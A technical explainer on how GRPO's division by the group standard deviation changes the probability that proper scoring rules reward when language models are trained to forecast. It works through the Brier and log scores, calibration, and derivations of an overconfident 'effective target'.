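# Standard-deviation normalization in GRPO and the incentive to forecast truthfully

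## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and how GRPO learns

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to forecast. The model states a probability for an event, and a formula computes a reward from that probability and whether the event happened. With the right formula, stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. But the rewards change the model's weights only through updates that the training algorithm computes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this kind of training, can compute updates that move the model toward a different probability.

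Two projects illustrate the tasks. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a small language model to predict the results of biology experiments by estimating how likely turning down one gene is to strongly change a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained an agent that searches dated news articles and then gives probabilities for events from the prediction market Polymarket. Both projects had only outcomes to train on, not true probabilities, so the reward formula has to lead the model to good probabilities using outcomes alone.

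### Proper scoring rules

The report, p, is the probability that one sampled response states for the event. The outcome, Y, equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The true probability, q, is the chance of the event given the information the model has. If an agent does its own research, q therefore depends on what it finds. Ye and colleagues distinguish the probability supported by all the news up to a given date from the probability supported by the articles the agent found. Once the search is over, the best available report is the probability supported by those articles.

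A scoring rule takes a report and an outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the condition as S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q), where S(p, q) is the expected score of report p when the true probability is q. For a strictly proper rule, equality holds only at p = q. Brier proposed his score in 1950. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, recalls that early researchers thought of scores as a reward system for getting probabilities from human experts.

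Brier's rule, as a reward for a yes/no question, is −(p − Y)². Its expected value takes two lines:

E[−(p − Y)²] = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

= −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The second term does not contain p, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when p = q. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. A report of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, a report of 0.9 earns −0.25, and a report of 1 earns −0.30. These differences are small compared with the effect of the outcome itself. A report of 0.9 earns −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it does not.

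The other common choice is the logarithmic reward, the log of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, which is log p if Y = 1 and log(1 − p) if Y = 0. The expected reward is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, so this rule is strictly proper too. It gives a larger penalty for a confident mistake than the Brier reward does. If the model reports 0.99 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier reward is −0.98 and the log reward is about −4.6. If the model had reported exactly 1, the log reward would be minus infinity. Developers therefore keep reports away from 0 and 1. Bereket and Leskovec asked their model for a whole percentage from 1 to 99. Ye and colleagues set a minimum for the probability inside the logarithm, and note that the rule is then no longer exactly proper over the full range of reports.

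The linear score gives the model a reward of p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. Gneiting and Raftery discuss it as a rule that has intuitive appeal but is not proper. The expected reward is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which is linear in p, so the best report is 1 for any q above one half. Plain accuracy, which gives a reward of 1 for being on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, because when q = 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same reward.

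When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the report is a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_K, one for each outcome, that add up to one. The log reward is the log of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier reward is minus the sum of the squared errors over all K entries, where the target is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. For K = 2 this is exactly twice the yes/no value, so Brier scores from papers that use different versions are not directly comparable.

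### Calibration, and what the Brier score adds to it

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. For yes/no events, a model is calibrated if the events to which it assigns probability p happen with frequency p. An overconfident model reports probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies, for example 95% for events that happen 70% of the time.

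The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues took from a 2015 paper by Naeini and co-authors. To compute it, sort the reports into bins of equal width, take the gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of forecasts it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |frequencyₘ − average reportₘ|

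Bereket and Leskovec use ten bins. Zero is perfect.

A low ECE alone is not much of an achievement, though. A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated and, as Bröcker points out, not very informative. The Brier score catches the difference, because it splits into parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the split, which goes back to Murphy in 1973, for the average of (p − Y)². This is the Brier reward without its minus sign, so here lower is better:

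Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the reported probability and how often the event happens when that probability is reported. Despite the name, a large reliability term means bad calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate, and it grows as the forecaster better separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

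In Siegert's example, a forecaster who is overconfident in one case in six, and exactly right in the rest, scores worse than a constant forecast. The true probability is 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55, each equally often. The forecaster reports it exactly, except when it is 0.55, when the report is 1. The uncertainty term is 0.21, the resolution about 0.029 and the reliability about 0.034, which gives a Brier score of roughly 0.215. Always forecasting the base rate of 30% would give a slightly better score of 0.21. The forecaster's ECE is only 0.075.

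Bröcker proved that the same split exists for every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes, so the log score has its own reliability and resolution terms. With real data, Murphy's version is exact when forecasts take a limited set of values, but *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out that it is not exact for continuous forecasts.

### From a reward to an update

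A language model assigns a probability to every response it might give to a question. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. A forecasting response typically contains some reasoning, then the report. Training repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more probable.

The policy gradient specifies how to adjust the weights. For each sampled response, it multiplies the reward r by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. Averaged over many samples, this product equals the gradient of the expected reward. The method uses only the value of the reward, so it never needs to differentiate the scoring formula.

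Using the raw reward r as the multiplier makes the updates noisy. Brier rewards are never above zero, so multiplying by r would push down the probability of every sampled response, with bad responses pushed down more than good ones. The average update is still correct, because probabilities sum to one and the responses that were not sampled become more likely, but it takes many samples to approach that average. Subtracting a baseline b, an estimate of the reward a typical response to the question would get, reduces this noise. The multiplier is then r − b, so responses that score above the baseline become more likely and those that score below it become less likely.

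Subtracting the baseline b does not change the expected update, provided that b does not depend on the response it applies to. The average of the log-probability gradient over all responses is the gradient of their total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying by b leaves it zero. The baseline may depend on how the event turned out, since the model writes its response without seeing the outcome.

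The number that finally multiplies the gradient is the advantage. Algorithms in this family differ largely in how they compute it.

### GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm, gets its baseline from a second neural network called the value model, which learns to predict the reward from each point in a response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, introduced GRPO to remove the value model for two reasons. A value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it must predict the reward at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

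GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same question and lets them serve as each other's baseline. If the rewards are r₁, …, r_G, response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (std + ε)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the G rewards in the group. Every token in the response receives this same number. The small constant ε was not in the original formula. Later versions include it to avoid dividing by something close to zero, and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* sets it to one millionth by default. GRPO also takes over from PPO a clipping rule that limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Neither changes how the advantage comes out of the rewards.

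Suppose three responses in a group of eight solve a mathematics problem correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. It argues for using the group mean in place of the value model, but presents dividing by the standard deviation as an ordinary normalization step.

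The method spread quickly. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, and trains with a variant that still divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training library from Hugging Face, also still lists this division as the default, with groups of eight.

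Forecasting fits the same template, with a proper scoring rule in place of the correctness check. Answers to a mathematics problem are checked against a fixed solution, but a forecasting question resolves once, by chance as far as the model can tell. The trainer scores all G reports against that single outcome Y, so sampling more responses does not provide more outcomes to score against.

In this example, a group contains reports of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on an event whose true probability is 0.7, and the reward is the Brier reward. The table shows each reward minus the group mean, before any division.

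| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over outcomes (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

On any single question, the update favours an extreme report, 0.9 if the event happens and 0.6 if it does not. The true probability does best only in the last column, which averages the two outcomes in proportion to how often they occur. Training on thousands of questions does this averaging implicitly, and this is the only way the propriety of the score can affect the model's weights.

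The group mean differs slightly from a textbook baseline because it includes the reward of the response it applies to. Bereket and Leskovec show that in GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G. The factor is the same for every report, so it doesn't change their order, and leaving each response out of its own mean removes it. The mean also depends on the outcome (in this group it is −0.075 if the event happens and −0.575 if it does not), but this does no harm. The standard deviation depends on the outcome as well.

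## How dividing by the standard deviation changes the probability that is rewarded

A proper reward teaches a model to report the true probability only if the average update points in the direction that raises the expected reward. Subtracting the group mean leaves this direction unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation can change it. When it does, the model learns to state a different probability even though the reward is still proper.

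### An example with two reports

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group has two responses, one reporting 0.7 and the other 0.9. The table shows the steps of GRPO's calculation for the 0.9 report with the Brier reward.

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over outcomes (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for reporting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
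| Group mean | −0.05 | −0.65 | −0.23 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
| Centred reward of the 0.9 report | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the 0.9 report has an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the average to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4, so training makes the report more likely.

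Reporting 0.9 here gains 0.04 seven times in ten and loses 0.16 the other three times, so it loses on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gains and losses the same size. Only their frequency then matters, so reporting 0.9 gains on average.

Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator instead of G. Ye and colleagues do this in the runs where they test dividing by the standard deviation, and they also add one millionth to it. The 0.9 report then gets about +0.71 or −0.71, and the average is +0.28, which is smaller than with G but still positive.

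Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that in any group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The group becomes a contest in which the better score gets a fixed prize, whatever the margin. This is a well-known problem in forecasting competitions. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters competing for a single prize. The first thinks an event has an 80% chance, and the second thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Their real-world example is the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest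 run by the data-science site Kaggle, who explained afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

This incentive affects a language model in training even if the model doesn't reason about it. With the division, all that matters is how often a report scores above the group mean, and in this example the 0.9 report does so 70% of the time.

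Sampling more responses does not help as long as they all report either 0.7 or 0.9. In a group of eight with two reports of 0.9 and six of 0.7, each 0.9 report gets +1.73 if the event happens and −1.73 if it does not. The gap between the two scores is 0.08 if the event happens and 0.32 if it does not, but the centred reward and the standard deviation are both proportional to the gap, so it cancels.

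### Why subtracting the group mean does no harm

The harmlessness of the group mean has a short proof. Write gᵢ for the gradient of response i's log-probability, rᵢ for its reward, and J for the expected reward. GRPO without the division averages gᵢ(rᵢ − mean) over the group. The mean is the sum of all G rewards divided by G, so the expected value for response i has three parts:

E[gᵢ(rᵢ − mean)] = E[gᵢrᵢ] − (1/G) E[gᵢrᵢ] − (1/G) Σ E[gᵢrⱼ], where the sum runs over the other responses j

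The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, ∇J. The second is the same thing divided by G. The third part is zero. To see this, fix the outcome. The reward rⱼ then depends only on response j, which the model sampled independently of response i, so the average of the product gᵢrⱼ is the product of the two averages. The average of gᵢ is zero, so the product is zero too. This is true for each outcome separately and therefore also on average, which leaves

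E[gᵢ(rᵢ − mean)] = (1 − 1/G) ∇J

The result is exact for every group size above 1. A group of two halves the expected gradient and a group of sixteen shrinks it by a sixteenth, but its direction is always right. In the two-report example, the model reports 0.7 half the time and 0.9 half the time. Its average reward is −0.23, so the 0.9 report's true advantage is −0.02. In a group of two, the 0.9 report's advantage is −0.02 if the other response reports 0.7 and zero if it also reports 0.9. These are equally likely, so the average is −0.01, which matches the expected (1 − 1/2) times −0.02.

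*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that excluding each response's reward from the mean it is compared with multiplies the advantage by G/(G − 1), which restores the full gradient.

The rewards within a group are not independent because they all depend on the same outcome, so the proof fixes the outcome first. It also requires each reward to depend only on its own response and the outcome. Gao and colleagues study rewards that break this requirement, such as a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. With such a bonus, rⱼ changes with response i, the third part of the sum is no longer zero, and subtracting the mean gives a response credit for lowering the rewards of the others. In groups of two, subtracting the mean cancels a symmetric diversity bonus completely. An ordinary forecasting score includes no diversity bonus, but a developer who added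 one to encourage varied forecasts would lose the proof's guarantee.

The same proof fails when we divide by the standard deviation. The factor 1/(std + ε) depends on whether the event happens, so it cannot be moved outside the expectation as a constant.

### The effective target

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the probability that the update rewards, and a formula gives the new one. Let S(p, k) be the score that report p gets if outcome k happens. For each outcome k, let μₖ be the average score of the model's current reports and σₖ the standard deviation of those scores, called the score spread. A large σₖ means that the score depends strongly on the report if k happens, not that the event is uncertain. In the two-report example, the spread is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not.

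Start by supposing that outcome k has happened. As the group grows, its mean reward approaches μₖ and its standard deviation approaches σₖ, by the law of large numbers. The advantage of a response that reported p therefore approaches

(S(p, k) − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε)

The next step is to average over the outcomes, each of which happens with its true probability q(k):

average advantage of p = Σₖ [q(k) / (σₖ + ε)] · (S(p, k) − μₖ)

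The terms with μₖ are the same for every report, so they act as a baseline and do not affect the average update. What remains is a weighted sum of the scores. In the ordinary expected score the weights would be the true probabilities, q(k). Here they are q(k)/(σₖ + ε), and they don't add up to one. If Z is their sum, dividing each weight by Z gives a proper probability distribution:

q̃(k) = q(k) / [(σₖ + ε) · Z]

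The average advantage is then Z times the expected score of report p if outcome k had probability q̃(k), minus a constant. Z affects only the size of the step. Since the score is strictly proper, the best report under these probabilities is q̃ itself, so q̃ is the effective target.

If every outcome has some chance of happening, the effective target q̃ equals the true probability q exactly when all the score spreads are equal. Equal spreads cancel, but if any two differ, the ratio between those two outcomes' probabilities changes.

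For a yes/no question the formula is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of the effective target = true odds × (σ₀ + ε) / (σ₁ + ε)

where σ₁ is the spread if the event happens and σ₀ the spread if it does not. In the two-report example the true odds are 7 to 3 and the ratio of the spreads is 4, which gives odds of 28 to 3, or a probability of 0.903. A report of 0.9 is much closer to this than a report of 0.7, so training favours it.

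The formula also works for the earlier group with reports of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The standard deviation of its rewards is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not, so the effective target is 0.87.

| Report | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

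In the last column, reports closer to 0.87 rank higher. Dividing by the standard deviation moves the report of 0.9 from the lowest average to the highest.

Bereket and Leskovec published an approximate version of the result for yes/no outcomes in August 2025. They assumed a large group and ignored the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation. Two lines of their appendix have r + μ where they should have r − μ, but the formula in their main text has the right sign. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues proved the result for any finite number of outcomes. They took the large-group limit explicitly, so they did not have to assume that the mean and the standard deviation are independent.

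Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper, and the best report becomes proportional to the weight times the true probability. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) credits this result to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan. Dividing by σₖ + ε is the same as multiplying by a weight of 1/(σₖ + ε), so the effective target is a special case.

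Lerch and colleagues considered a different weight. People often judge forecasters only on extreme events, which gives extreme outcomes a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. In their simulation, a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information has an average logarithmic penalty of 1.22, while an "extremist" whose forecasts are all far too high has a penalty of 5.90. When only the highest 5% of outcomes count, the penalties are 2.30 and 1.88, so the extremist looks better. GRPO's weights are never zero, so its distortion is usually milder, but it arises in the same way.

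Witkowski and colleagues ran into the problem when they designed a fair competition that turns forecasters' scores into chances of winning a lottery. They rejected the obvious method, dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, because the sum can differ between outcomes, and in their setting this pushes reports toward the less likely outcomes. Instead, with n forecasters, they set each one's chance of winning to 1/n, plus 1/n times the difference between her own score and the average score of the others. That difference is the advantage a response gets in reinforcement learning when the baseline is the mean reward of the other responses.

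Weather forecasters use a related statistic, the skill score, which subtracts the score of a simple reference forecast from a forecaster's average score and divides the result by the gap between a perfect forecast's score and the reference's. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, though, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With many events, the denominator hardly depends on any single outcome. Enlarging a GRPO group does not have this effect, because all its responses are scored against the same outcome. The group's standard deviation converges as the group grows, but to a different value for each outcome.

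### Why the scale of the score disappears

Ye and colleagues also give an argument that needs no large-group limit. Suppose a developer multiplies the score by a positive constant aₖ that depends on the outcome, and perhaps adds another constant bₖ:

new score = aₖ · S(p, k) + bₖ

All responses in a group share the same outcome, so the added constant and the multiplier are the same for each of them. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the mean. The multiplier scales the centred rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels in the division. If ε is zero and the responses do not all have the same reward, the standardized advantages are unchanged.

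But the new expected score gives outcome k a weight of q(k) · aₖ, so the report with the highest expected reward is now proportional to q(k) · aₖ. The old and new scores have different best reports but produce identical advantages, so the update cannot be right for both.

In the two-report example, suppose the developer multiplies the reward by 4 if the event happens and leaves it unchanged if it does not. The 0.7 report now earns −0.36 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not, and the 0.9 report earns −0.04 or −0.81. The average is −0.40 for the 0.7 report and −0.27 for the 0.9 report, so 0.9 is now the better report. The best report under this reward is 2.8/3.1, or 0.903. GRPO with the division computes the same advantages of +1 and −1 as before.

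The effective target from the previous calculation is also 0.903, because multiplying by 4 raises the first score spread from 0.04 to 0.16, equal to the second. When the spreads are equal, the division does no harm, so the standardized update is correct for this new reward. In effect, the division replaces the developer's chosen score with a rescaled version in which every outcome has the same spread. This removes the difference in size between the penalty for a wrong 0.9 and the gain from a correct one, which is part of what makes the Brier reward proper.

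The constant ε keeps the cancellation from being exact, but a typical value of one millionth is negligible next to standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.16. A larger ε weakens the distortion because it brings the ratio of the two denominators closer to 1. In the example, the effective target would be 0.81 with ε = 0.1 and 0.72 with ε = 1, and it approaches the true probability as ε grows.

### What the derivation assumes

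The formula describes a simplified version of GRPO, and real training runs depart from it in several ways.

The formula assumes that all responses in the group are based on the same evidence, so they share one true probability. This holds when the prompt contains everything the model is given, as in Bereket and Leskovec's biology task. It fails for the agent that Ye and colleagues trained, which searches separately for each of its sixteen responses to a question, so two responses may draw on different articles. One could then give a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, and both could be right given their evidence. The standard deviation of such a group combines differences in evidence with differences in judgement, which the formula does not separate.

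The responses must also be independent draws from the same policy, with no influence from the outcome. This excludes setups where one response can read another before answering. It also excludes leaks, such as a search tool that returns an article published after the event, because a confident report may then reflect knowledge of the answer.

The large-group limit is a strong assumption, since groups can be small in practice. Bereket and Leskovec sampled four responses per question when they trained their language model. In a small group, the standard deviation varies from one sample to the next, and it depends partly on the response whose advantage it scales, since an unusual report raises it. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves for normally distributed rewards that the standardized advantage is a biased estimate at any finite group size. With two responses, the effective target is not even approximately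 right. If the event is more likely than not, the highest report always has the highest average advantage, so the only target is certainty. For example, if the model chooses equally often among 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average advantages are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, and a fifth report of 0.99 would do better than all of them.

The derivation also assumes that the score is the whole reward. Developers usually add penalties for badly formatted answers, and these affect the standard deviation too. In Ye and colleagues' system, a response with no usable answer gets −3 whether or not the event happens, made up of −2 in place of a forecasting score and a format penalty of −1. Suppose one response in sixteen fails this way, and the rest report 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. Their Brier reward adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, so the valid responses average −0.10 if the event happens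 and −1.30 if it does not. The failed response is further from the others when the event happens, so it raises the standard deviation more in that case. The standard deviation becomes 0.71 if the event happens and 0.52 if it does not. Among the valid reports, the effective target drops from 0.90 to 0.63, which is below the true probability. A few failed answers can therefore reverse the effect of the division in the groups where they occur.

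The derivation also omits clipping. The formula describes the first update from each batch, and clipping has no effect on that update because the policy is still the one that produced the responses. Bereket and Leskovec found nearly identical results with and without clipping in a small synthetic experiment, so this omission seems to matter least.

A more technical condition is that reports come from a fixed, finite list and every score is finite. Whole percentages from 1 to 99 satisfy this condition, but a logarithmic reward that allows reports of exactly 0 or 1 does not.

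### A target that moves with the model

The effective target depends on the score spreads, which depend on the reports the model currently makes. In the next table, the true probability stays at 0.7 and the reward is the Brier reward, but the model's reports vary from row to row. In each row, the model reports the two probabilities equally often.

| The model's two reports | Score spread if the event happens | Score spread if it does not | Effective target |
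|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

Only the second row has the right target. If training starts there, the first steps move the model toward 0.7. But as the reports rise, the spreads become unequal and the target moves away from the truth. Ye and colleagues therefore call the formula a local incentive. It gives the direction of the next step for a given set of reports, but does not show that training will ever reach the target.

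The division is less of a problem when answers are simply right or wrong, because the best answer to each question stays the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already criticized it in that setting, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximizes an increasing function of s, the probability of a correct answer, so the maximum is still at s = 1. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this function is 2 arcsin √s for large groups.

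A right-or-wrong reward has only two values, so its average, s, determines its standard deviation, √(s(1 − s)). The rescaled gradients are therefore the gradient of a single function. Forecasting scores can take many values, and two sets of reports can have the same average score but different standard deviations. In general, the standardized update is then not the gradient of any function, so GRPO with the division does not maximize a fixed objective.

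Training can still converge without an objective, at a point where the average update is zero. Finding that point usually requires numerical computation. Gao and colleagues studied a nine-billion-parameter model that picked one of four options and earned a bonus for variety. They found no closed formula for GRPO with the division, so they computed the point numerically. With group sizes of four and eight, the trained model's probability for each option ended within 0.01 of the predicted value.

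## When the result is overconfidence and when it is another error

Unequal score spreads move the effective target away from the true probability, in either direction. For a yes/no question, the direction depends mostly on where the model's reports already are. When the reports are close together, one short formula gives the target for every smooth proper scoring rule.

### Reports that lie close together

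If the reports cluster tightly around a value m, with standard deviation s, each score is almost a straight line in the report over that range. The standard deviation of the scores is then about s times the steepness of that line.

Properness fixes how steep the two lines are relative to each other. The expected score, q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0), has its maximum at p = q, so its slope there is zero. The slope of S(p, 1), times q, must therefore cancel the slope of S(p, 0), times 1 − q. This holds for every q, so at any report m the two slopes are in the ratio (1 − m) to m, with opposite signs. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state this as a theorem, which they credit to Shuford and co-authors. A differentiable score is proper exactly when its slope at m is (1 − m) · w(m) if the event happens and −m · w(m) if it does not, for some weight function w that is never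 negative. The spreads therefore satisfy

σ₁ / σ₀ = (1 − m) / m

The Brier reward has slopes 2(1 − m) and −2m, so w is always 2. The log reward has slopes 1/m and −1/(1 − m), so w is 1/(m(1 − m)). The ratio is (1 − m)/m in both cases.

The odds of the effective target are the true odds times σ₀/σ₁, if ε is negligible. That makes them the true odds times m/(1 − m). With logit for the logarithm of the odds, the formula becomes a sum:

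logit(effective target) = logit(q) + logit(m)

This formula and its consequences below are not taken from either source. They follow from combining Reid and Williamson's theorem with the effective target.

If the model is well calibrated, m = q, and the target's log-odds are twice those of the true probability. True probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 give targets of 0.69, 0.94 and 0.99. The next table shows an event with a true probability of 0.7, for a model whose reports start too low and then move to each new target.

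| Reports close to | Effective target (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.845 | 0.927 |
| 0.927 | 0.967 |

The first two steps move the reports to the true probabilities, and the later steps move them past those values. Real updates are smaller than these jumps, so the table shows the path the reports take but not how quickly they follow it.

Each step adds logit(q) to the log-odds of the reports, whatever their current value. The reports therefore stay put only if logit(q) = 0, which means q = 0.5. For any other event they drift toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer the true probability, and they drift more slowly when q is close to 0.5. If the reports start at the true probability, the target passes 0.99 after five steps when q = 0.7 and after 22 steps when q = 0.55.

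When q = 0.5 and the model's reports lie close together, the target equals whatever the model already reports. A model that says 80% for a coin flip then has no incentive to lower its forecast. If its reports are more spread out, it has a slight incentive to move toward 50%. For example, the target is 0.798 when Brier-scored reports of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are equally frequent.

### The same result as a linear score

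The drift also follows from the standardized advantages directly. In a narrow cluster, let z be the number of standard deviations by which a report lies above m. If the event happens, higher reports score better, and the division turns the report's centred score into z. If the event does not happen, higher reports score worse, and the result is −z. The average advantage is

q · z + (1 − q) · (−z) = (2q − 1) · z

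This is the improper linear score again, whose expected value also has a slope of 2q − 1 in the report. In the earlier example with reports of 0.7 and 0.9, the higher report has z = 1, and the formula gives +0.4, as the full calculation does.

Without division by the standard deviation, Reid and Williamson's theorem gives the expected score a slope of (q − m) · w(m) near m, which is positive when the reports are below the true probability q and negative when they are above it. With the division, the slope 2q − 1 does not depend on m, so its sign is the same whether the reports are too low or too high. If q = 0.6 and the model reports about 0.9, the correct update lowers the reports, but the standardized update raises them.

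The weight function w has also disappeared. Developers choose a proper score largely for its weight function, which sets how much an error counts in each part of the probability range. To study this choice, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model with five scores in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. One of them, Beta(8,8), puts about 1,300 times as much weight on 0.5 as on 0.9. The Brier score weights both equally, and the log score puts nearly three times as much weight on 0.9. If Turtel and colleagues had divided by the standard deviation, all five scores would have produced the same advantages in any group of closely spaced reports, apart from small corrections for curvature. They left out the division to keep each score on its original scale, because dividing would have made the scale of the learning signal depend on the forecasts sampled in each group.

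### Three policies and a feedback loop

Bereket and Leskovec simulated how the bias changes as a model's reports change. They used the log reward and an event with a true probability of 0.7, and ran 100,000 groups of 1,000 responses for each of three policies. The first policy chooses uniformly among the whole percentages from 1 to 99. The second peaks at the true value of 70%. The third is heavily overconfident, with most of its reports above 95%.

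Under the uniform policy, the average advantages were close to the true ones with or without division by the standard deviation. Under the second policy, the division made the advantages of overconfident reports too large, and under the third policy the error was larger. Without the division, GRPO's average advantages stayed accurate under all three policies. The results with the Brier reward were similar.

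The effective-target formula accounts for these results. The table applies it to the three policies.

| Policy | Score spread if the event happens | Score spread if it does not | Effective target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Centred on the truth | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Overconfident | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The uniform policy is symmetric around 0.5, so the spread is the same whether or not the event happens, and the target is right. For the overconfident policy, the spread is about 33 times larger if the event does not happen, so the penalty for a confident miss is divided by a number about 33 times larger than the gain from a confident hit is.

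Bereket and Leskovec infer a feedback loop in which training makes confident reports more common, which increases the bias toward them and makes them more common still. The logit formula describes the same loop, because raising the log-odds of the reports raises the log-odds of the target by the same amount.

They also suggest that every strictly proper score will produce overconfidence, because such scores are strictly concave, but they leave the proof to others. When the reports lie close together and on the same side of 0.5 as the truth, the claim follows from the slope condition for any differentiable proper score, whether or not it is concave. When the reports are spread out, the claim is not true in general.

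### Stray reports can reverse the error

The logit formula does not apply when the reports are far apart. Suppose nine reports in ten are 0.7, the true probability, and one in ten is 0.1. The formula would predict overconfidence here, because the average report is 0.64.

With the Brier reward, the two reports' scores differ by 0.72 if the event happens and by 0.48 if it does not. The larger spread when the event happens lowers the effective target to 0.61. The standardized update therefore rewards underconfidence here. In a large group, a report of 0.6 would have an average advantage of 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the correct report of 0.7.

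The stray reports matter so much because they are far from the others. With only two distinct reports and the Brier reward, the ratio of the spreads depends on the midpoint between the reports, here 0.4, and not on how many responses contain each one. A small minority of very low reports can therefore push the target below the truth. Training makes reports of 0.1 rarer, and once they are gone, the effect ends and the remaining reports follow the logit formula.

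### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues prove that the effective target is at least as concentrated as the truth if the score spreads never decrease from the most likely outcome to the least likely. The proof compares outcomes in pairs. The division multiplies the ratio of the likelier outcome's probability to the less likely one's by the less likely outcome's spread over the likelier one's, after adding ε to each spread. Under the condition this factor is at least 1, so no such probability ratio can shrink. For every k, the k most likely outcomes therefore have at least as much total probability in the effective target as in the truth.

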